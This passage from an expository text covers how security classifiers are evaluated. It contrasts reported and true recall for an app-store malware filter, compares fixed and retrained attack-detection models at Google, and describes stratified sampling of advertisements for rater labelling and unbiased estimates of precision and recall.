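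The precision is more credible than the recall. The classifier flags about 800 apps a day. Over 90% are updates that staff can check quickly against earlier versions, which leaves fewer than 80 for full inspection. Malware that the classifier misses is found mainly through user complaints, and otherwise through the store's other checks and the researchers' own examination. If the classifier catches 96 malicious apps and four more are found in these ways, recall appears to be 96%, but if another 20 go unnoticed, the true recall is 80%. Unnoticed malware also enters the next training set labeled as goodware. Since the store never ran an unchanged classifier alongside the updated one, the steady results don't show how much the retraining helped.

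Momeni and colleagues did make that comparison at Google, for commands that give an attacker remote control of a computer. One model stayed fixed. The other retrained every day on the analysts' verdicts, and had 180 days of such updates before the comparison began. Both then classified the same year of commands:

| | Attacks found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 43 | 107 | 29% |
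| Updated model | 53 | 30 | 64% |

The updated model found every attack that the fixed one found. This is good evidence that retraining on analysts' verdicts helps, but without a third model retrained on verdicts for randomly chosen commands, we can't tell whether the choice of samples mattered. The system sends analysts the commands with the highest scores rather than the most uncertain ones, on the grounds that attacks are so rare that the model always has more to learn from them.

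In live use from September 2023 to May 2025, precision generally improved for the four kinds of attack that Momeni and colleagues plotted. They calculated it from the latest 100 investigations. For remote-control commands, which produced 0.48 cases a day, 100 investigations cover about seven months. The system also resets its threshold after every retraining to keep the number of cases near a target.

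Momeni and colleagues don't report live recall, and a small random audit could hardly measure it. About 70,000 commands a day pass the first filter for remote-control attacks, and the classifier forwards about five. If the classifier missed one attack a day, a random sample of 100 from that day's 70,000 commands would have a 0.14% chance of including it.

To deal with rare cases, Sculley and colleagues grouped advertisements by language and by whether they were new, recently blocked or already running, then divided each group into bins by predicted probability of harm. Raters labelled a sample from every bin. The middle bins mainly provided training data, much as uncertainty sampling does, and the high bins were mainly used to catch harmful advertisements that the automatic system had let through. Because the sampling probabilities were known, the same labels also gave unbiased estimates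 of precision and recall.

Within each bin, advertisements that users had seen more often were more likely to be selected, so the estimates reflected what users encountered. Using one shared sample instead of a separate sample for each purpose increased the effective impact of the raters by 50% and cut the time needed for unbiased measurements by a factor of ten, at no extra cost. Sculley and colleagues rescaled the precision and recall in their published graphs to protect sensitive data. Miller and colleagues complain that the account doesn't give the number of reviewers or the benefit of adding more.
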